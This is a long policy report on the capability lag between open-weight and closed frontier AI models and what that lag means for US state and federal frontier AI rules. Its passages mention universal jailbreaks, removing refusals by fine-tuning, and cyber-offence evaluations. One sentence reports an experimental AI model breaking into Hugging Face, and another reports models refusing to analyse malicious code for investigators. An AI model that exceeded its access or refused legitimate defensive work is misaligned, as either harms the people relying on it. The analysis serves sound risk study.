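# Open-weight capability lag and how long a US frontier AI rule reduces risk

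## What a frontier AI rule covers and what it leaves out

A frontier AI rule legally requires developers of the most capable AI models to test, safeguard, secure or report on them. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. California has such a rule in force, New York and Illinois have passed their own, and Congress debated a national one throughout the second half of 2026. These rules target catastrophes more than everyday harms. The leading bill in Congress, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

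What such a rule can achieve depends on how developers release their models. A model consists of weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets people use the model only through its own service or a licensed host. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and alter. People often loosely call such models "open source", though most developers release neither the training data nor the training code. In September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them.

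So a US rule may bind frontier companies while developers elsewhere publish models that are only a few months behind. This report is about whether the rule would then remove catastrophic risk or only postpone it.

### What a developer can still do after release

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or its host controls, so the developer can scan traffic for signs of misuse, ban accounts, tighten filters overnight or take the model down. These safeguards can fail. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals across many topics) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a company that learns of a jailbreak can patch the model for all its users at once.

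When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer never sees their requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM series. It marks the protocols in an existing risk framework for frontier models that assume the developer can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. Those protocols fail once the weights are public. A safety fix also reaches only the users who choose to install it.

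One safeguard remains when a model's weights are released, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and that training is part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, which can remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the refusals by accident. Only one person has to remove them, because the altered copy can then circulate like the original. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so at the frontier this risk lies mostly with well-resourced actors.

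Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, another nonprofit, gave it. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

A release is also permanent. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them once other people have copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the features that set open-weight models apart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing misuse as a shared international interest because the risk spreads across borders with the weights and no government can reverse the release.

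The developer's control can also hinder honest users. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's investigators first turned to commercial American models. According to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, these models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The case for open weights also rests on outside scrutiny, research and cheaper access, and these benefits may outweigh the added risk. The argument over a frontier rule depends only on open release removing the controls that the rule tells developers to use, whether or not open release is a mistake.

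### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. In the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large developers have heavier duties, chiefly to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

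Both thresholds apply to open-weight and closed developers alike, whatever country they work in. In practice, though, a good deal falls outside them. One threshold measures computing power rather than capability, so a developer that reaches the same capability with less computing power stays outside the law. The other measures revenue, which is an odd measure for companies that give their main product away. A start-up with a first-rate open-weight model and $400 million in sales escapes the heavier duties. A foreign company can also post its model on a public website without staff, offices or customers in California, which leaves the state little to enforce against.

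New York's RAISE Act builds on California's framework and also classifies developers by training compute and revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois passed SB 315, which the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as a frontier model safety bill, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups the three state laws as closely related, in a field that includes transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Foreign developers pose the same problem for all three states, because each state has leverage only over companies with assets or business there, and none can recall model weights once they are released.

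### The federal testing framework

At the end of 2026, the US federal government had no binding rule on frontier AI, only an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. The order instructs several agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber ability. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government jointly choose which partners get early access. The order expressly creates no licence, permit or clearance requirement.

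The federal trigger is a model's cyber capability, whereas the states use the number of computing operations. The order doesn't mention open weights, so as worded it would cover a downloadable model with high enough cyber scores. Open-weight models were excluded two months later, in private. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that on August 3 the White House said the framework was final but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. Officials met the leading companies the next day.

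Accounts of that meeting agree that the framework exempts open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that the framework asks only the makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber ability to submit them, and exempts open-weight models from US companies such as Nvidia. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face the tests either. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also report an exemption.

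The reports trace back to unnamed sources, possibly the same ones. They are decent evidence of what officials said in the room but weaker evidence of what the framework's text provides, and the White House had published nothing that would settle the question. In September a coalition was still asking for the text, arguing that Congress needs it to write its own law (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

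Because of the exemption, government testers lose access to open-weight models in the 30 days before release, when a bad result could still change the decision to publish. They can still download the model on release day like anyone else. The loss matters more with American developers, since a Chinese developer might have declined a voluntary invitation anyway. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended a flexible arrangement, saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after it had gone through its process. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had asked for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, and The Straits Times describes the exemption as a setback for him.

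### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, would make federal oversight mandatory. It covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. All of these developers would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks when they deploy it, and report serious incidents. Those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, they would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The spending test fits open-weight developers better than California's revenue test does, because a company can spend heavily on models that it gives away.

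The bill's definitions do not exempt open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification and copying, and the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can call for a new risk assessment. But several of the bill's tools depend on the model being closed. The cybersecurity duty applies to "nonpublic" weights. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend work on a model, its deployment or its internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would not affect copies that other people already hold.

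Under the bill, a model's help with a biological or cyber weapon counts toward catastrophic risk if it is "assistance that is not publicly available". The text does not quite settle whether a closed model's help becomes publicly available, shrinking its developer's duty, once an open-weight model gives the same help. A neighbouring clause excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only "from a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that the drafters did not want one model's release to excuse another.

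The bill's terms were still unsettled at the end of the year. Its July version would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind. On November 19 Trahan released an outline, without the full text, that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. It also lists many rival proposals, including a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. On December 2, *Panelists Debate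 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

### The objection that the rule has only moved a date

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

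The argument is strongest if we assume that the rule works perfectly. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to find and exploit flaws in hospital software without expert help. Its developer obeys every duty, catches every misuser and prevents any theft of the weights. In July, a developer outside the rule publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Everyone the first company turned away can now download the second model, remove any refusals and use it unmonitored. The rule has delayed attackers' access by six months (an invented figure, for illustration), but from July onward the danger is the same as it would have been without the rule.

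The rule's duties continue after its protection lapses in July. The closed developer still pays for tests and audits, and its honest customers still get refusals, while an attacker can use the open model without them. Because no one can undo the release of open weights, a legislature that regrets the outcome in August cannot recover the lost months.

Defenders of a rule can accept all of this and still argue that a temporary delay may be worthwhile. If a catastrophe has some chance of happening in each month that attackers have the capability, a six-month delay avoids six months of that risk, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. People can also use the time to fix security flaws before attackers get a model that could help exploit them. The June executive order relies on this idea, although it never mentions open weights. It gives trusted partners early access to covered models so that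 they can strengthen critical infrastructure, and it sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. It also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

That answer depends on how long the lag is and how long each defense takes. Six months might be enough to patch a widely used program but far too little to stockpile a vaccine. If the lag is actually six weeks, even patching the program in time looks doubtful.

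## How the lag is measured

Published estimates of the capability lag in 2026 ranged from about two to ten months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from which tests the measurers used, what they counted as an open-weight model catching up, and which day they measured the lag.

### Months, points and forecasts

The capability lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a test score and an open-weight model reaching it. On a chart of test scores over time, with one line for the best closed model and another for the best open-weight model, the lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. The vertical distance is the score gap, the difference in points on a given date.

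The score gap and the lag can change separately. If a closed developer releases a much stronger model tomorrow, the score gap jumps at once, but the lag keeps growing by one day per day until a better open-weight model comes out. A frontier AI rule gains time, so its value depends mostly on the lag.

Researchers measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model available today and working out how long ago closed models were equally good. A legislator would rather have a forecast of how many months open-weight models will need to match today's frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, a study that Ihle (2026) announced in May, includes an example of a measured lag. OpenAI released its closed model o1-preview in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same scores in January 2025, about 4.3 months later. Nobody could have measured that lag until R1 existed,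 and using it to predict the next catch-up assumes that open-weight developers will keep the same pace.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.2. In late May 2026, Epoch reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months.

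Epoch calculates the lag for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by that day, then finds the most recent date on which the best frontier model was not significantly better than it. The lag for that day is the time since that date. The four-month figure is the average of these daily lags.

ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch uses a bootstrap to decide whether one model is "significantly better" than another. A bootstrap is a standard way to measure how much a result depends on the particular data used. Epoch draws benchmark scores at random from its full set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's ECI from that sample and repeats the process many times. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier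 model if it beats that model in at least 5% of the samples.

The 5% rule favors open-weight models, since a model can pass it while probably being weaker. It also shortens the lag when scores are noisy, because a model with patchy test results will beat a stronger one by luck more often. If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. The six-month figure is closer to a best guess on the same data, while the four-month figure is useful for estimating how early a capability might already have spread.

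For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on April 20, 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5's score but lower than the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on November 18, 2025. By best-estimate scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. If no open-weight model overtook it, the lag had passed six months by May 28. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the 5% rule it may well count as matching a later closed model.

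Epoch calculates the score gap more simply, by subtracting one score from the other on each date. The gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), with a gap of 7 points (0 to 14). Its newer estimate of four months is well inside that interval, so the increase is thin evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind. Epoch also changed its method. In October it averaged the horizontal distance over score levels, not over days as in the newer estimate, and it could include only levels that open-weight models had already reached.

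The lag has also varied widely around the October average. Epoch put DeepSeek-V2 about 14 months behind GPT-4. But by its ratings, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for part of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini. A law that took effect just before a release like Llama 3.1 would have reduced risk for much less time than the average suggests.

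### CAISI's exam scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and found a lag of about eight months, twice Epoch's average for the same spring.

CAISI borrows its scale from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams of varying difficulty. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

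$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It gives equal weight to each field it tests and to each benchmark within a field.

Ability is scored in points, and a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A lead of $D$ points therefore multiplies the odds by $10^{D/400}$. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take about 28 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

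CAISI converts points into months by comparing a model with earlier American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted trend lines through each country's successive record holders, and the American line led the Chinese one by about eight months. This is a lag between countries, and it matches the open-weight lag only while the best open-weight models are Chinese and China's closed models are no better than its open ones.

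In DeepSeek's own results, by contrast, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's results agree fairly well on familiar public tests. In CAISI's runs, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But V4 Pro scored 46% against 63% for Opus 4.6 on abstract reasoning puzzles from the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it can't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

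One ability score per model is a simplification. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, listed results by benchmark and gave no lag in months. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, it scored 56.2%, well behind the older Claude Opus 4's 66.7%. Any single lag for Kimi K2 Thinking would therefore depend on the weight given to mathematics.

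### Public tests and private ones

*How far behind are open models?* also finds a split between familiar and unseen tests, using 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. For most benchmarks, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points. The lag is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model first doing so. The recent lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available.

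The most likely explanation is tuning. When the questions are public, a developer can train on them or on close imitations, or fail to filter them out of the training data, which raises scores faster than ability. Closed developers can do the same, so tuning shortens the measured lag only if open-weight developers do more of it. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert presumes that they do slightly more, because leading Chinese developers want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting, because the models are themselves strong.

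Some of the difference may come from how the models are tested. People who run private tests often rent open-weight models from outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Two of the private sources may also favour closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The ARC puzzles pass through closed companies' servers during testing. The authors point out that either kind of exposure would make the lag look too long. Subject matter also complicates the comparison, because all three benchmarks they class as reasoning tests are private.

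The evidence that the lag grew is therefore stronger than the evidence that it nearly doubled. CAISI also found growth using its own test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, adds support with a benchmark on reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed closed ones on that benchmark by about seven months in September 2026.

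The study also measures the lag differently from Epoch's index. Epoch takes today's best open-weight model and finds when closed models reached the same level. The study takes each level of performance and records how long open-weight models took to match closed ones. The two results can be quite different because open-weight models improve in jumps. Suppose closed models gain some ability in January. The best open-weight model released in March falls just short of it, and the next one, released in September, easily exceeds it and equals a closed model from June. The September model is three months behind the frontier, but open-weight models took eight months to gain the ability. The eight-month lag is the relevant one for a rule aimed at one dangerous ability.

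### One model, three answers

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and three comparisons put it anywhere from two to six months behind.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model that set a new open-weight record, it finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched GPT-5.4. Z.AI placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

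| Comparison | Closed model matched | Release of that model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall scale | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | about 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, as read in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Z.AI's own comparison | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | about 2 months |

Z.AI made its claim while discussing coding benchmarks, so it isn't quite a claim about general ability, and it looks doubtful even for coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it measured GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that benchmark, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. On the public GPQA-Diamond questions, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8, scoring 91.4% to Opus's 90.9%. Someone who looked only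 at science questions and contest mathematics could reasonably conclude that the lag had almost disappeared.

Some of the remaining difference comes from when the lag is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures it only on days when an open-weight model sets a record, which is when the lag is shortest. Epoch's average also includes the weeks between records.

Lag estimates from Artificial Analysis and CAISI cannot be converted into one another with a fixed correction, because the gap between them varies by model. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Artificial Analysis found a lag of 2.2 months, the smallest on record, while CAISI found eight. For GLM-5.2, the two estimates differ by less than three months. CAISI's own figures also do not show that the lag shrank from eight months to six between April and June, because the 15 benchmarks behind the later result, for GLM-5.2, did not include ARC-AGI-2,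 one of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done worst.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

Epoch can only score models with enough public test results, and closed developers do not always release their best models. A lag measured without those models understates how far open-weight models trail what the leading companies have already built. CAISI, however, was able to test Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 80.1% on PortBench, nearly twice GLM-5.2's result.

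Whether to count a closed model that hasn't been released depends on what the lag is used to measure. An attacker gains nothing from a model that never leaves the company, so the delay from a rule starts when the attacker could otherwise have used the model. For defenders, the useful period can begin months earlier, when the developer first learns what the model can do and warns someone.

### How hard the testers tried

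Testers can also underrate a model by running it badly. Researchers call getting a model's best performance "elicitation." Elicitation matters more for open-weight models because the tester or an outside host has to set them up, while developers provide closed models ready to use. Weak elicitation of open-weight models makes the lag look longer than it is.

Small choices in how a model is tested can change its scores. CAISI notes that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.AI supplies for them. CAISI used that prompt and Z.AI's recommended settings, and it checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.AI's published results. Serious testing mistakes therefore probably don't explain the six-month lag.

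CAISI did not measure everything a determined user could do. It tested GLM-5.2 with the refusals that Z.AI had trained into it, which a user can remove. It also used a standard agent program and capped the amount of text each model could process on agentic tasks. Those limits keep the comparison even, but someone with one task in mind could build better tools around the model and spend more on each attempt. People also keep improving a model's results for months after its weights are released, and a test in the release month misses those gains.

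### Old tests and new ones

Long-run trends in the lag are also hard to measure because each benchmark can separate models only within a limited range of ability. Strong models eventually all score close to 100% on a test, while a test hard enough for 2026 models is one that nearly all older models fail. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that models from 2023 score so low on the current Artificial Analysis index that their order is noisy. It excludes one early model that the index had wrongly ranked first among open models.

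SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* divides the history into eras and compares models on the benchmarks that mattered in each, starting in 2023, when Meta's Llama-2-70B first brought an open model near the frontier. This makes the comparison within each era fairer, but no single measure covers the whole period, which is another reason to be careful with claims that the lag has steadily grown or shrunk since then.

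### From release to home computer

The lag ends when people can download the weights, which may be some time after the developer announces the model. The analyst firm RedMonk found that this delay has generally grown, according to a summary of its work in the Japanese outlet @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but published those of Llama 3.1 96 days after the announcement. A measurement that ends at the announcement will understate the lag.

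People can download a model without having the hardware to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, and RedMonk considers the larger Kimi K3 impractical to run locally. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. If the largest open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, the same ability could take up to eight more months to reach home computers. Epoch's estimate is old for this field and may no longer hold for the largest models of late 2026.

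Advocates of a rule can count this extra delay as protection only against people who cannot get better hardware. A teenager with a gaming computer may have to wait, but a criminal group that can rent servers, or a government with its own, has the capability on release day.

Tuning to public tests and missing closed models make published lags too short, while weak elicitation and leaked private questions make them too long. Nobody has measured all four effects on one scale. The evidence is strongest for tuning, since tests with unpublished tasks keep showing longer lags. For general capability in 2026, four to eight months is a reasonable working range, with the upper half more likely for tasks that developers could not tune their models for.

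### Forecasts and the figures since October

Forecasts of the lag are unreliable even when the past data are good, because they depend on which trend is extended. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a blog post from June 2026, forecast in its title that a frontier open model would arrive on December 3, 2026. In the post's data, the average lag across 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag on the coding index had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the others it had grown moderately. The lag would vanish within months if the coding trend continued, but would stay about the same if the average trend did.

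Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from November, reported that Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The article suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lost access to chips and to the outputs of American models. Lags that long had occurred before. The widest in *How far behind is open-source AI?* was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's October figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which covers cyber ability only.

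Tom's Hardware also gave the Artificial Analysis index scores at that point: 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese one. This 18-point gap is not directly comparable with the 9-point gap in June (60 to 51), because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between and the Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added ones. Neither gap converts directly into months.

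The most recent general measurement is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which calculated how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, the day Doubleword had named, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. An attacker can use whichever open-weight model is better, so the protection a rule gives depends on the shorter lag of 93 days.

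## The lag in cyber and biological capabilities

A frontier AI rule can keep a hacking capability from attackers only until an open-weight model can do the same hacking. In 2026, open-weight developers caught up on different capabilities at different rates, so the lag on a general index, which combines many capabilities, was not a good guide to the lag in hacking.

CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, but its cyber ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months old. Using the overall lag to plan for cyberattacks would have overestimated the protection by about two months. Epoch AI's estimates differ in the opposite direction, with an average general lag of four months from January to May and a cyber lag of six to seven months in October. Adding a standard correction to the general lag therefore won't reliably give the cyber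 lag.

Cyber ability is a mixture of skills, and a model can lead on one while trailing on another. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, in which a model builds attacks on known software flaws, and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 was at least level with Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on the puzzles (70.5% to 65.6%) but well behind it on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%). GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a little over half of Opus 4.8's 38.1%, even though the two models scored about the same on graduate-level science questions.

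### The UK study of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023 and published its first estimate of the open-weight lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models, using short tasks and long simulated attacks.

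The 70 short tasks cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI graded them by the experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen are for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner, and eight for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

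GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The expert-level match is weak evidence because that level has only eight tasks, so one task can change the score by 12.5 percentage points.

In the simulated attack "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a company's network and tries to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

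AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. If long tasks are the problem, ordinary progress on office and programming work would also make open-weight models better attackers, and the seven-month lag could shrink without anyone training a model to hack.

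AISI's earlier internal tests found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The cyber lag therefore seems to have shrunk during a period when private tests of general ability suggested a growing lag. The evidence that it shrank is moderate, because AISI's new range of 4 to 7 months overlaps slightly with the old one and is based on two models.

AISI also warns against using the four-month result as a forecast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps. The four-month lag therefore shows how quickly open-weight developers matched earlier, slower progress, and AISI says it does not predict whether they will match the April models.

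### What more tokens can buy

AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did no special work to improve their performance. The measured lag may also overstate protection because the open-weight models cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

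According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of the jobs it can handle, measured by how long a human would take. It estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Time horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so by this measure an open model could handle jobs about half as long as the best closed model could. Lyptus Research also found that extra tokens can make a large difference.

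GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its token budget from two million to ten million. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. If open-weight models gain as much from a larger budget, a patient attacker could make up for a six-month lag by paying for more tokens. But they may gain less. DeepSeek V4 Pro remained far behind in the simulated attack despite a budget of 100 million tokens per run, and a low price doesn't help an attacker if the model always fails at the same step.

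### Average scores and the hardest step

Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 model to users on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the UK AISI and the US CAISI tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a lag in months, but its results show why a lag based on average scores can mislead.

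ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful attack it can. It can earn credit for up to 16 milestones. An early one is crashing the program, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any commands on the target and so take it over. A model's score is the share of milestones it reaches.

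Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Earlier in July, CAISI had measured 38.1% for Opus 4.8, though the two rounds are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier one. Kimi K3 was much further behind on arbitrary code execution, which it did not achieve on any of the 41 flaws. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on 20 of them on average. All of Kimi K3's points came from earlier milestones, which can help a security researcher but do not give an attacker control of the machine. A model with a success rate of up to about 7% could still fail all 41 tries by chance, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could never do it.

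On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

How far behind Kimi K3 was therefore depends on what an attacker needs. If one success is enough, an open-weight model had already got there in July. If the attacker needs to succeed reliably, it had not. Suppose each run succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

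$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

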